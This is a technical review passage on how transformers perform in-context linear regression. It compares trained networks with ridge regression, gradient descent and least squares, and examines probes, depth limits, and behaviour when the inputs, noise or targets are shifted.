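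An iterative method that stops early can give results very similar to ridge regression, so these networks do not necessarily compute a ridge solution. In a direction with eigenvalue s, ridge regression recovers the fraction s/(s + λ) of the true weight, while k gradient steps from zero recover 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ. With a suitable step size, both fractions are close to 1 for large eigenvalues and close to 0 for small ones. In the two-example prompt, two gradient steps and ridge regression gave the same prediction at one query.

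Akyürek and colleagues' reference algorithms include one gradient step on the whole context and one pass through the examples in turn, but not several steps on the whole context. A network with two to four layers that ran several gradient steps would therefore have matched none of them exactly, and ridge regression could easily have come closest. Deeper networks that ran more steps of a single method would be expected to show the same three phases, so the phases don't show that the network switches between three methods.

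The match with least squares is also imperfect. Least squares predictions are linear in the query for any given context. Akyürek and colleagues found that when the context contained fewer examples than dimensions, their network's predictions were close to the minimum-norm solution on average but not fully linear in the query. The predictions became more linear as examples were added.

### Looking for intermediate results

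Several methods could explain the behaviour alone, so Akyürek and colleagues also examined the activations of a network trained on four-dimensional problems. They used probes, small separate models that try to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations while the network's parameters stay fixed. They probed for the vector Xᵀy and the least squares weights, two quantities that appear in textbook regression methods.

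They trained a separate probe for each layer and each number of examples. Each probe took a learned weighted average of the activations across token positions and passed it through either a linear map or a small neural network. The probes recovered Xᵀy accurately from about layer 7 and the regression weights from about layer 12. They read mainly from the most recent label's token until there were as many examples as dimensions, and then mainly from the later label tokens, about equally.

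The order makes sense because the usual formulas compute Xᵀy before the weights. But the neural-network probes worked better than the linear ones, so the activations seem to encode both quantities nonlinearly, unlike the constructions by Akyürek and colleagues, which store them as plain numbers.

Several things limit what the probes can establish:

- **A nonlinear probe can do part of the calculation itself.** If the activations contain the ingredients of w, the probe may learn to combine them, even if the transformer never does.
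- **The network may not use what the probe finds.** To test for use, researchers would need to change the encoded quantity and check whether the predictions change accordingly.
- **The two quantities do not separate the rival accounts.** Ridge regression and Newton's method both use Xᵀy, and so does the first gradient step from zero. An accurate network must also contain something close to the least squares weights by its later layers, whichever way it found them.

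Akyürek and colleagues partly addressed the first problem by training a control network on prompts where every regression weight was 1. Probes on this network had clearly larger errors. But the control network could make perfect predictions by adding up the entries of the query, so it did not need any information about the context. The comparison therefore shows that the main network retains and processes that information, but not which algorithm it uses. Probes for an approximate inverse of S, or for inputs transformed by I − γS, would be more informative.

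### Closed-form solvers in one dimension

The methods described so far are mostly iterative, but a transformer could also compute the answer directly. In one dimension, S is a single number, so least squares without an intercept needs only two sums and one division. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* built such a solver by hand. But neither its trained network nor the one in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* appeared to use only this formula, as described earlier.

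Separate training runs of such small networks may therefore produce different solvers, even with the same architecture and similar accuracy. Researchers have analysed only a few of the deeper networks in detail, and a mechanism found in one may likewise be absent from another that differs only in its random starting parameters.

### Why extra layers stop helping

If each layer performs one more iteration of a convergent algorithm, a deeper network should keep getting more accurate until it reaches the limit of the computer's numerical precision. Liu and colleagues tested this on the five-dimensional problems with 20 examples described earlier. At first, the error fell faster with depth than it does with steps of gradient descent, which agrees with the findings of Fu and colleagues. The gains then faded, and networks with 32 and 64 layers had similar errors, near the plateau of 10⁻⁸ mentioned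 earlier. Gradient descent reaches an error about a million times smaller.

Fu and colleagues had also seen slower progress in the last layers of their network. They suggested that training provides little incentive to reduce an error that is already tiny. Liu and colleagues looked for a further cause in the calculations that gradient descent and Newton's method require. They divided these into three basic operations, and trained transformers on each separately:

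- Copying information from one token to another.
- Applying a fixed linear map.
- Multiplying pairs of numbers in the input.

Two-layer transformers learned the first two operations with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸. For multiplication, the error was still about 10⁻⁶ even with eight layers, and wider networks and more attention heads did not solve the problem.

Liu and colleagues prove that one softmax attention head cannot exactly square its inputs, which is a special case of multiplication. Softmax attention returns an average of the values, which are linear functions of the tokens. If every number in the tokens is multiplied by ten, the output grows by a factor of about ten at most, but the squares grow by a factor of 100, so no choice of parameters works for all inputs. Linear attention does not have this problem because it multiplies the values by scores that can grow without limit.

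A standard transformer also has feed-forward layers, which can approximate multiplication. The constructions by Akyürek and colleagues use the smooth activation function GeLU for this purpose, through the formula

xy ≈ √(π/2) · (GeLU(x + y) − GeLU(x) − GeLU(y)).

For x = y = 0.1, this gives 0.00988 instead of 0.01. For x = y = 1, it gives only 0.34 instead of 1. A network can scale its numbers down before the multiplication and scale the result up afterwards, but the result then depends on a very small difference between larger numbers, so rounding errors become important. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained use ReLU instead. Its graph consists of two straight lines, so it can only approximate a product piece by piece.

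Inexact multiplication could also explain why fast early progress is followed by a plateau. If every layer performs an iteration but introduces small arithmetic errors, the prediction improves until its remaining error is about as small as the new errors, and further layers then make little difference. The plateau is therefore strong evidence against an exact numerical algorithm, but it is compatible with a rough version of GD++ or a Newton-like method.

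### Polynomial networks and high-precision training

To remove the multiplication problem, Liu and colleagues used polynomial architectures, which only add and multiply. Two examples are linear attention and BaseConv, which applies a learned filter along the sequence and multiplies the result, element by element, by a linear map of the same input. A BaseConv network they built by hand ran gradient descent to an error of about 10⁻¹³, even with 100 layers.

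But BaseConv did no better than a standard transformer when they trained it to solve least squares problems from start to finish. They therefore gave it the simpler task of computing the gradient of the squared error from the examples and a current guess for the weights.

Even on this task, ordinary training stalled. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to random variation between batches of training problems. When the error is already very small, this variation can hide the direction in which the parameters should move. They made two changes to training:

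1. They regularly compared the gradients from different batches. If the gradients pointed in similar directions, they reduced the learning rate to refine the parameters. If not, they increased it so that training could move on.
2. They smoothed the parameter updates with a moving average, which by itself reduced the final error by a factor of up to 100,000.

With this recipe, three-layer BaseConv and linear-attention networks learned to compute the gradient with a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹³. When an ordinary program used their outputs to update the weights repeatedly, the solutions had an error of around 10⁻¹². Liu and colleagues also trained networks to perform up to four gradient steps at once, with an error of about 10⁻¹⁰.

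Training deeper networks stably required layer normalisation, which made small networks over 1,000 times less precise. The researchers failed to train a network that runs gradient descent to convergence by itself. They chose the algorithm in advance and trained the networks on the correct result of each step or short series of steps, whereas the transformers in the earlier experiments learned only from the error of their final predictions.

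## What happens when the inputs are distributed differently?

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the rule linking inputs to outputs stays the same. In in-context regression, this means that w still comes from the training distribution. The best estimate of w depends on the examples in the context, not on how likely those examples were, so ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², or least squares if there is no noise, is still Bayes-optimal. But training pushes a network toward that solution only on the kinds of inputs that appear in training.

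### What the known algorithms predict

As noted earlier, gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.2 diverges when all the inputs of the two-example prompt triple. If the weights remain (2, 1), the examples become (3, 0) with output 6 and (3, 3) with output 9, so XᵀX and Xᵀy both grow by a factor of nine. The table shows the weights that each method finds:

| Method | Original inputs | Inputs tripled | Inputs divided by 3 |
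|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (1.4, 0.8) | (1.90, 0.99) | (0.43, 0.26) |
| One gradient step, η = 0.2 | (1.0, 0.6) | (9, 5.4) | (0.11, 0.07) |
| Two gradient steps, η = 0.2 | (1.48, 0.88) | (−24.1, −15.1) | (0.22, 0.13) |

Tripling the inputs multiplies both XᵀX and Xᵀy by nine, and these factors cancel in least squares, so its solution doesn't change. Ridge regression gets closer to the true weights when the inputs grow and further away when they shrink, because its penalty stays fixed while XᵀX changes. With tripled inputs, the first step of gradient descent overshoots and the second increases the error.

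A network that fails on tripled inputs is not running least squares or ridge regression, but it could still be running gradient descent with a fixed step size. Newton's iteration can also fail on these inputs if its initial guess at the inverse is fixed. Either method would work on tripled inputs if it set its step size or initial guess from each prompt's XᵀX.

Changing only the query is a stricter test. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero, after any number of steps, all predict w·x for a query x, where w depends only on the context. Tripling the query alone must therefore triple the prediction. A network whose prediction does not triple matches none of these algorithms, whatever step size gradient descent uses.

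### One layer cannot adapt to a new covariance

The trained one-layer predictor described earlier multiplies the average of yᵢxᵢ by a fixed matrix Γ⁻¹. If the test inputs have covariance Λ′, that average approaches Λ′w as the prompt grows, so the implied weights approach

Γ⁻¹Λ′w.

With long training prompts, Γ is close to the training covariance Λ. The weights are then correct if Λ′ = Λ, but otherwise they are generally wrong, however many examples the prompt contains. If all inputs are c times larger, Λ′ = c²Λ and the weights are c² times too large, which explains the factor of nine in the table. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett correctly conclude that the layer does not implement least squares. We would also expect this behavior from a layer that takes a preconditioned gradient step.

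The error depends on which distribution is used for training and which for testing. A layer trained on isotropic inputs and tested on inputs with covariance diag(1, 0.01) recovers only 1% of the second weight. The squared error is still only about 1% of the average squared output, as in the earlier example with this covariance. In the reverse case, the layer has learned to multiply the second direction by 100. On isotropic inputs, its second weight is therefore 100 times too large, and the squared error is about 4,900 times the average squared output.

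Von Oswald and colleagues trained their layer on inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, then tested it on inputs drawn uniformly between −α and α. As α grew, the layer's loss rose together with that of one gradient step. In their setup, the best step leaves an error of about half the average squared output at α = 1 and, by the same formula, about five times the average squared output at α = 2. The trained layer's failure therefore supports the gradient descent account, but it adds little to the earlier finding that the weights match.

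Could training on many covariances solve the problem? Zhang, Frei and Bartlett drew a new diagonal covariance for every training prompt and proved that gradient flow still finds the best single layer. That layer still fails, because it has only one matrix for all prompts. In their example, the variance λ of each input coordinate follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. With very long prompts, the layer must choose one multiplier b per coordinate to minimise

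E[λ(1 − bλ)²], which gives b = E[λ²]/E[λ³] = 2/6 = 1/3.

The implied weight is then λ/3 times the true weight, so it is correct only when λ = 3. On average, the prediction is a third of the correct value, and the mean squared error is a third of the mean squared output.

### More layers can help or hurt

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analysed linear attention with L layers that share their weights. After training on one covariance Σ with very long prompts, the network meets a new covariance Σ′. The part of w that it fails to recover is then w multiplied by

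(I − Σ⁻¹Σ′)ᴸ.

If the inputs are c times their usual size, L layers multiply the error in the weights by (1 − c²)ᴸ. At half the usual size, this factor is 0.75ᴸ, so twelve layers reduce the error to about 3% of its initial value. At twice the usual size, it is (−3)ᴸ, and twelve layers multiply the error by more than 500,000. Adding layers reduces the error if c is below √2 (about 1.41) and increases it if c is above that.

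Bordelon and colleagues also gave every training prompt a differently rotated covariance. No fixed matrix can undo every rotation, so training leads to plain gradient descent with the same step size in all directions. One layer then leaves some error even with unlimited examples, but adding layers steadily reduces it. They call the result a general-purpose algorithm. It generalizes across rotations, but the eigenvalues of the covariance were the same in every training prompt, so the learned step size can still be wrong for inputs of a different scale.

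Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, proved that no transformer with a fixed number of linear or ReLU attention layers can predict accurately at every scale of the context. For any weights and any noiseless problem with a non-zero answer, some rescaling of the context makes the prediction wrong by at least 25%. With linear attention, the prediction is a polynomial in the scale. This polynomial is zero when the scale is zero, and it can stay close to a non-zero constant over a wide range of scales only if its degree is high.

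The theorem places the failure somewhere between the training scale and a scale 36L² times larger if the layers can only perform preconditioned gradient steps, or 2ᴸ times larger if their weights are unrestricted. With L = 12 layers, these upper limits are 5,184 and 4,096 times the training scale, so limited depth does not by itself explain a failure at three times that scale. The theorem also does not cover softmax attention.

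Gatmiry and colleagues also show that layers with separate weights can fit their training covariances too closely. Suppose XᵀX is always s times the identity, and training uses only s = 1 and s = 8. Two layers with step sizes 1 and 1/8 leave the fraction

(1 − s)(1 − s/8)

of the weights unrecovered, which is zero at both training values. Halfway between them, at s = 4.5, the fraction is −1.53, so the network does worse than one that always predicts zero. A looped network has to use the same step size twice. With η = 2/9 it leaves 0.60 of the weights at s = 1 and s = 8, but further loops reduce the error everywhere between them.

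They prove a more general version of both halves of this example. For some training distributions, a multilayer network with the lowest possible loss fails after a shift that is exponentially small in the number of layers. Looped networks avoid this if the training data include enough large eigenvalues in every direction. In experiments with 20 examples in ten dimensions, they trained on two, five or nine values of s between 1 and 8 and tested on values up to 0.5 away. The looped networks were more robust in all three cases.

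This protection applies within the range of the training eigenvalues. The looped network in the example diverges once s exceeds 9, and tripling the inputs multiplies s by nine. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a looped transformer's preference for simple solutions can worsen its performance when the inputs change scale.

### Standard transformers under moderate shifts

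Garg and colleagues tested their 12-layer softmax transformer on several kinds of shifted inputs without retraining it. The table below compares its errors at 40 examples with those of the best single linear layer with very long prompts. The linear layer's errors are calculated from Γ⁻¹Λ′w. Least squares would have no error in any row.

| Change in the inputs | Best single linear layer | Garg's transformer |
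|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0006 |
| Divided by 3 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Divided by 2 | 0.56 | 0.013 |
| Multiplied by 2 | 9 | 0.043 |
| Multiplied by 3 | 64 | 0.58 |
| Context inputs in one orthant | 7.7 | 0.004 |

The errors for the single layer are fractions of the average squared output, so always predicting zero would score 1. If the transformer's errors are on the same scale, its error is 30% of the average squared output at one extreme of input scale and 58% at the other. If Garg and colleagues instead divided the errors by d = 20 at every input scale, always predicting zero would score 0.11 for the smallest inputs and 9 for the largest. The transformer would then be worse than always predicting zero on the smallest inputs and reasonably accurate on the largest. Either way, its error at the two extremes is 500 to 1,000 times its usual error.

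The errors on ordinary prompts already ruled out exact least squares. These results also rule out ridge regression with a fixed penalty, which would become more accurate as the inputs grew. They don't fit the simplest forms of gradient descent either. When the inputs double, one fixed step overshoots by a factor of four and twelve shared steps diverge, but the transformer's error is only 0.043. The transformer must partly adjust to the scale of the prompt.

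For each prompt, Garg and colleagues drew all the context inputs from one random orthant, a region where every input has the same pattern of signs, like a quadrant in two dimensions. The query could have any signs. The errors were 0.062 at 20 examples and 0.004 at 40, compared with 0.02 and 0.0006 on ordinary prompts. They conclude that the network does not rely on a version of nearest-neighbour search, which would do badly when the query lies far from all the examples.

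The test is harder than it looks because the context inputs no longer average to zero. The average of xxᵀ has one eigenvalue of about 13.1, in the direction of the shared signs, and 19 eigenvalues of about 0.36. A fixed gradient step badly overestimates w in the first direction and underestimates it in the rest, which gives the error of 7.7 in the table. The transformer's error is almost 2,000 times smaller, which is strong evidence that it does something more adaptable than one gradient step.

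Another test used inputs with a skewed covariance, which had random eigenvectors and an i-th eigenvalue proportional to 1/i². The transformer's error followed that of least squares up to ten examples and then levelled off, while the least-squares error kept falling to zero. In most cases the transformer's error was less than half that of nearest neighbours.

The eigenvalues here differ by a factor of up to 400, and the ten largest account for 97% of the average squared output. A network that recovered w perfectly in the corresponding ten directions but learned nothing about the other ten would have an error of only about 0.03, so a low plateau doesn't show that the network has learned w in every direction.

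**Unusual queries.** When Garg and colleagues changed only the length of the query, the error rose little for queries up to twice as long or down to one-sixteenth as long, and grew slowly beyond that range. The network is much less sensitive to the scale of the query than to the scale of the whole prompt. However, any linear predictor would do equally well at every query length, so even this slow growth in error is a departure from all the reference algorithms.

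Another test used a query that repeated one of the context inputs. With ten examples in 20 dimensions, the network's error was 0.001. Minimum-norm least squares would have zero error, whereas the best single gradient step for ten examples would leave an error of about 0.24. The network can therefore reproduce a label from its context almost perfectly even when it has too few examples to determine w.

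Garg and colleagues found that larger networks usually handled the skewed covariance and the different orthants much better than smaller ones, even where they were only slightly better on ordinary prompts. So networks that perform similarly on familiar data can differ considerably when the input distribution shifts.

### Training on varied inputs

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also trained GPT-2-style transformers in 20 dimensions, some on inputs with identity covariance and others on inputs with the exponential variances described above. They tested both groups on inputs with random covariances, at the original scale and with all variances multiplied by 4 or 9, which makes the inputs two or three times larger.

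The networks trained on a single covariance still worked on random covariances at the original scale but failed at the two larger ones. Those trained on random covariances did better on the larger inputs but still did not match least squares at the largest scale. Larger nonlinear networks can therefore benefit from training on varied inputs in a way that a single linear layer cannot.

The largest scale was still far outside the training data. The average variance of a coordinate at that scale is 9, and an exponential variable with mean 1 exceeds 9 only about once in 8,000 draws. The remaining error shows that the network's method does not extend to all scales, but training on those scales might still succeed.

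*Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) compares a transformer with the posterior mean, which is the exact Bayesian answer, instead of with least squares. It also finds that the transformer is more sensitive than the posterior mean to multiplying the inputs by a constant.

### Severe shifts

In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) argue that useful tests should concentrate on inputs that were very unlikely in training, because two networks with the lowest possible training loss can differ only on such inputs. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested Garg's architecture with 12 and 16 layers on ten-dimensional problems, with and without label noise.

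The comparison models were set-based networks, which ignore the order of the examples, as least squares does. They apply an MLP to each example, average the results, and use further MLPs to combine the average with the query. The networks had between 4 and 26 layers.

During training every input coordinate had mean 0 and variance 1. In the tests the mean moved to 2, which Ahuja and Lopez-Paz call a mild shift, or to 4, which they call severe:

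| Mean of each coordinate | Average squared length of an input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Both kinds learned in context, and transformers came closer to least squares |
| 2 | 50 | Transformers degraded gradually, while set-based networks became erratic |
| 4 | 170 | Neither kind learned in context |

Least squares would still be exact on noiseless data after ten examples in all three rows. A network's ranking on ordinary prompts did not predict its ranking after the shifts. The set-based networks are a useful control because their design suits the problem, yet they performed less well than the transformer under the first shift. Something in the transformer's architecture or training must make it generalize better to unfamiliar data.

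Even the mild shift is large. Only about one training input in four million has a squared length of 50 or more, and the mild test uses prompts made up entirely of inputs about that long. Inputs of the length typical under the severe shift would in practice never occur in training. The network's failure under the severe shift rules out exact least squares but gives little evidence about how it handles inputs closer to its training data.

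### Outputs that stop growing

Naim, Fouillé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining Learning Linear Functions in Context*, studied an even simpler problem, one-dimensional functions f(x) = ax + b. They trained more than 30 networks from scratch, with up to 12 layers, and drew a, b and x from the same distribution during training. They left the first two predictions out of the error because two noiseless examples with different inputs determine such a function.

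Their main tests widen the distribution of the coefficients a and b rather than that of the inputs, so they are not tests of covariate shift. For the 12-layer network trained with a standard deviation of 1, the average squared errors were:

| Standard deviation of a and b | Network | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 199.3 |

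Naim and colleagues conclude that the networks do not perform linear regression, either by least squares or by gradient descent. Poor performance on new data does not in general rule out gradient descent, as the tripled inputs show, but it does in these tests. With the inputs unchanged, multiplying a and b by ten multiplies the labels and every gradient descent prediction by ten. The error as a fraction of the average squared output should therefore stay the same, but in the table it rises from almost zero to 37%.

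They trained one network on functions f(x) = ax + b with a, b and x all between −5 and 5, so every output in training lay between −30 and 30. Their plots show that on f(x) = 9x, the network was accurate until the correct answer reached about 30 or −30, and its predictions stayed roughly constant beyond those values. The function reaches 30 at about x = 3.3, well inside the training range for inputs, so the limit here depends on the size of the answer rather than the size of x. On f(x) = 40x + 40, the predictions were erratic everywhere.

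This failure differs from that of gradient descent with too large a step, which makes predictions too large. Predictions that level off are not linear in the query, so they don't match any of the reference algorithms. Naim and colleagues suggest that the network instead finds similar sequences from its training data and adjusts their values to fit the prompt. The plots are compatible with that idea, but also with a network that approximates least squares internally and cannot output large numbers.

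*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the second possibility. It finds the same boundary values for polynomials and traces them to a bottleneck at the final readout. GPT-2-style networks have one such limit by design because they apply layer normalisation just before the linear readout. This gives every internal vector roughly the same length, up to a learned rescaling, so the readout can't produce a number above some maximum, whatever the earlier layers compute.

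Therefore, no network with this design can match least squares on every prompt, because least squares predictions can be arbitrarily large. A researcher who makes the correct answer large enough will always find a failure, but can infer nothing from it about the layers before the readout.

### "Robust" or "failure"

Garg and colleagues describe their network as "quite robust" to the shifts they tried, while Naim and colleagues describe a systematic failure. Their measurements differ less than their descriptions. In the one-dimensional table, the error at a standard deviation of 3 is 0.3, which is less than 2% of the error from always predicting zero, but least squares has zero error.

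Garg and colleagues asked whether the network had learned anything that worked beyond its training distribution. They compared it with least squares and with weak methods such as nearest neighbours, and most of their tests kept the average squared length of the inputs the same as in training. They report that the network is less robust when the inputs change scale. Naim and colleagues asked whether the network had learned the whole class of linear functions, a standard by which any persistent error is a failure, and they tested it much further from the training data.

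The transformer can fairly be called robust in the orthant test, where its error stays at 0.004 even though a fixed gradient step would fail badly, but not when the inputs are tripled.

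## What happens when the noise or the size of the targets changes?

Researchers can also keep the inputs fixed and change the targets, which are the outputs given in the context, by adding noise to them or multiplying the task's weights by a constant. They can calculate in advance how these changes affect least squares, ridge regression with a fixed penalty and gradient descent, then test whether a network's predictions change in the same way.

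### A penalty carried over from training

Training on noisy data pushes a network towards ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², as explained earlier. If the noise level changes after training, the network may keep using the penalty that suited its training data.

The cost is easy to calculate in one dimension. Let S be the sum of the squared inputs in the context. The expected squared error of the ridge estimate of w is

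(λ²τ² + σ²S) / (S + λ)².

The first term comes from shrinking the weight and the second from fitting the noise. The table uses S = 10 and τ² = 1 for a network trained at noise variance 1, where the best penalty is 1:

| Test noise variance | λ = 1, kept from training | Best λ for the test noise | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

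At noise variance 9, ridge regression with the old penalty has an error of 0.75, which is much worse than that of the best possible method. If a network had the same error, a researcher who compared it only with the best method might conclude that it had stopped doing ridge regression. A fair test therefore compares the network with both methods.

In 2025, Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on noisy targets and tested it on noiseless ones. Its error was similar to that of ridge regression and higher than the errors of least squares and a transformer trained without noise. They take this as further evidence that the learned mechanism depends on the training distribution. It does, but ridge regression with a fixed penalty would also have a higher error on noiseless targets. With λ = 1, for example, its normalised error is about 0.004 on noiseless prompts with 40 examples in 20 dimensions,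 roughly seven times the 0.0006 of Garg's network, which was trained without noise.

### Adding noise to a network trained without it

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on noiseless data, then tested it with noise of variance 1 added to the targets in the context. Its error closely followed that of least squares except when the number of examples was close to the input dimension of 20. Even there, its error peaked, as the error of least squares does.

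This peak is part of a pattern called double descent, in which the error falls, rises and then falls again as examples are added. A small case shows why extra data can hurt. Suppose the true weights are (2, 1) and the first example is the input (1, 0) with output 2. Minimum-norm least squares returns (2, 0), so the second weight is off by 1. The second example is the input (1, 0.1), whose correct output is 2.1, but noise raises it to 2.6. The only weights that fit both examples are (2, 6), so the second weight is now off by 5. It is this large because the two inputs are almost parallel, and a difference of only 0.1 between them has to produce a difference of 0.6 in the outputs. Ridge regression with λ = 1 would set the second weight to about 0.1.

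With about as many examples as dimensions, the inputs usually leave some direction almost uncovered, and least squares magnifies the noise in that direction. With fewer examples it leaves more directions at zero, and with more examples it can average out the noise. For 20 dimensions and noise of variance 1, the expected normalised errors are:

| Examples | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
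| 10 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 22 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.053 | 0.047 |

The expected error of least squares is infinite at 19, 20 or 21 examples, because a few prompts have enormous errors. The table also shows that the two methods differ little at 10 or 40 examples, so the peak around 20 is the best evidence that the network does not use the penalty that would suit the noise. Garg and colleagues note that this is unsurprising, since the network was trained on data without noise.

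The network's match with least squares is more informative past the peak than before it. With up to 20 examples, some weight vector always fits the noisy targets exactly, so the prompt looks like a noiseless prompt from another task. A network that matches least squares on noiseless prompts should match it here too, at least while those weights are not unusually large. With more than 20 examples, no linear function fits the noisy targets exactly, and methods that agree on noiseless data can give different predictions. A method that solved for w from the first 20 examples and ignored the rest would be perfect on 40 noiseless examples, but with noise its expected error would be infinite, compared with 0.053 for least squares. The close match on longer prompts therefore shows that the network combines the examples in much the same way as least squares does.

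The weaker match near 20 examples is consistent with an approximate method. Gradient descent that stops after a fixed number of steps can amplify noise only by a limited amount, so its error peaks lower than that of exact least squares.

*Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) repeats this test and lists noisy regression among the settings where the transformer performs notably worse. Some decline is unavoidable, because even the Bayes-optimal predictor has an error of about 0.047 with 40 noisy examples.

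### Training on several noise levels

If the noise varies between training prompts, no single ridge penalty is best for all of them. *Transformers as Statisticians* trains a GPT-2-style network on 20-dimensional problems where the noise has a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. The task weights had variance 1/20, so the best penalties were 0.2 and 5, respectively. A single network trained on both noise levels came close to ridge regression with the right penalty at each level, for every context length up to 40. With 20 examples, it also did better than ridge regression with any single penalty. Networks trained at only one noise level did well at that level and worse at the other, as ridge regression with a fixed penalty would.

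The prompt does not state the noise level, but the scatter of the targets is evidence of it. Suppose a prompt has ten examples, all with input 1, and their targets average 1, so the least squares weight is 1. Suppose also that τ² = 1 and the noise variance is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The ridge estimate is 0.91 if the variance is 1 and 0.53 if it is 9. The Bayes-optimal estimate averages the two, weighting each by the probability of its noise level given the targets. If the squared deviations of the targets from their average add up to 18, the lower noise level is about seven times as likely, and the estimate is 0.86. If they add up to 27, the higher level is almost eight times as likely, and the estimate is 0.57.

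*Transformers as Statisticians* constructs a network that solves this problem more simply. The network splits the context into two parts, fits ridge regression with several penalties on the first part, and keeps the fits that best predict the second. Its error is close to Bayes-optimal for long contexts in high dimensions. Both approaches give similar errors, so the experiment cannot show whether the trained network selects a penalty, averages several ridge estimates, or does something else. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) extends the idea beyond linear tasks, proving that a transformer trained on functions of varying smoothness can reach the best possible rate of improvement for each new function because it approximates the posterior mean.

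*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* shows how even linear attention can adapt to a noise level that changes from prompt to prompt. The experiments used 20 examples in ten dimensions. The table gives each method's loss minus the loss of ridge regression given the noise level. Always predicting zero would have a loss of 10.

| Method | Noise standard deviation 1 or 3 | Uniform between 0 and 7 |
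|---|---|---|
| Ridge with one tuned penalty | 0.222 | 0.530 |
| GD++, seven layers | 0.222 | 0.530 |
| Ridge with the noise estimated from the residuals | 0.051 | 0.092 |
| The same, with the estimate tuned | 0.021 | 0.068 |
| Linear attention, seven layers | 0.010 | 0.057 |

GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs, does no better than ridge regression with a single penalty, because its prediction is a weighted sum of the targets with weights that depend only on the inputs. The expected squared error of any such predictor depends on the noise only through its average variance. The best such predictor is therefore ridge regression with λ equal to that average divided by τ². When the noise standard deviation is 1 or 3, the average variance is 5, so GD++ can do no better than ridge regression with λ = 5, however many layers it has.

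The less restricted linear attention networks don't have this limit because their layers can also multiply targets by each other. One operation shrinks every target by an amount that depends on the sum of the squared targets, which tends to increase with noise. Another makes the gradient step smaller when the residuals of the least squares fit are larger. Both act like a stronger penalty on noisy prompts. The weakness of the first operation is that large task weights also increase the sum of squares.

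The researchers also tested noise levels that did not occur in training. After training on noise with standard deviations of 1 and 3, networks with unrestricted matrices had a lower loss on the training distribution than networks with diagonal matrices (0.010 against 0.018 with seven layers), but they did worse at unseen noise levels. The ranking on the training distribution also did not carry over to shifted inputs.

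A network that has learned its training problem can still predict poorly at noise levels it has not seen. In the one-dimensional case with S = 10, a Bayes-optimal predictor for noise standard deviations of 1 and 3 would never use a penalty above 9. At a standard deviation of 5, its error would be at least 0.92, while the right penalty of 25 would give 0.71.

### Multiplying the targets

Least squares, ridge regression with a fixed penalty and gradient descent from zero with fixed step sizes are all linear in the targets. For a given set of inputs and a given query x, each predicts

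ŷ = Σ aᵢyᵢ,

where the coefficients aᵢ do not depend on the targets. In one-dimensional ridge regression, for example, aᵢ = xᵢx/(S + λ). Multiplying noiseless targets by ten therefore multiplies the squared error by 100 and, as noted earlier for gradient descent, leaves the relative error unchanged.

If the task weights grow and the noise stays the same, the best penalty changes too, a complication that noiseless tests avoid. With S = 10, noise variance 1 and weights ten times their training size, the old penalty of 1 gives a squared error of 0.91, while the new best penalty of 0.01 gives 0.10.

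*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* includes a useful control for such a test. The functions have the form ax + b, without noise. Both coefficients are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 in training, and from a range up to ten times wider in testing. The comparison includes Nadaraya–Watson regression, which averages the targets of nearby inputs, and kernel ridge regression, which applies ridge regression to transformed inputs. Both methods make predictions that are linear in the targets.

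| Method | Squared error, original range | Squared error, range ten times wider | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaraya–Watson | 0.023 | 2.75 | 120-fold |
| Kernel ridge, Gaussian kernel | 0.002 | 0.230 | 115-fold |
| Kernel ridge, polynomial kernel | 0.000022 | 0.0023 | 105-fold |
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 27.06 | 3,000,000-fold |

The first three increases are close to the expected factor of 100. The transformer is the most accurate method in the original range but by far the least accurate in the wider one, where its error is about 60% of the average squared output.

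The limit on output size described in the previous section explains only part of this failure. The researchers removed that limit by training a network without the final layer normalisation. This network was still accurate on familiar functions, but its error still rose sharply as the coefficients grew. The earlier layers must therefore also handle large targets badly.

They also divided each prompt's targets by their scale and multiplied the prediction back afterwards, but report that the failure remained. This is hard to reconcile with a pure change of scale, because if both coefficients grow by the same factor, the rescaled prompts are identical to those from the original range and the relative error cannot change. Any remaining failure would have to come from another shift, such as wider inputs, or reflect the growth in squared error that every linear method shows.

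Liu and colleagues report an even larger increase. They trained a 12-layer transformer on five-dimensional problems like those described earlier, then tested it with the unknown weights, and therefore the targets, scaled up tenfold. Its mean squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸, a million times more than the hundredfold increase that linearity allows. The change is easy to misread as one to the inputs, because their notation uses x for the weights. The input matrix keeps the same range of singular values, so the same step size still suits gradient descent, and an unsuitable step size cannot explain the increase.

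The error grew by a factor of 10⁸ partly because it was so small to begin with. If it started near the plateau of 10⁻⁸ that the deepest networks reached, it would have risen to about 1. The average squared target after scaling is in the hundreds, so the squared error could still be less than 1% of that. The result is strong evidence against a linear method, but it does not show that the predictions became useless.

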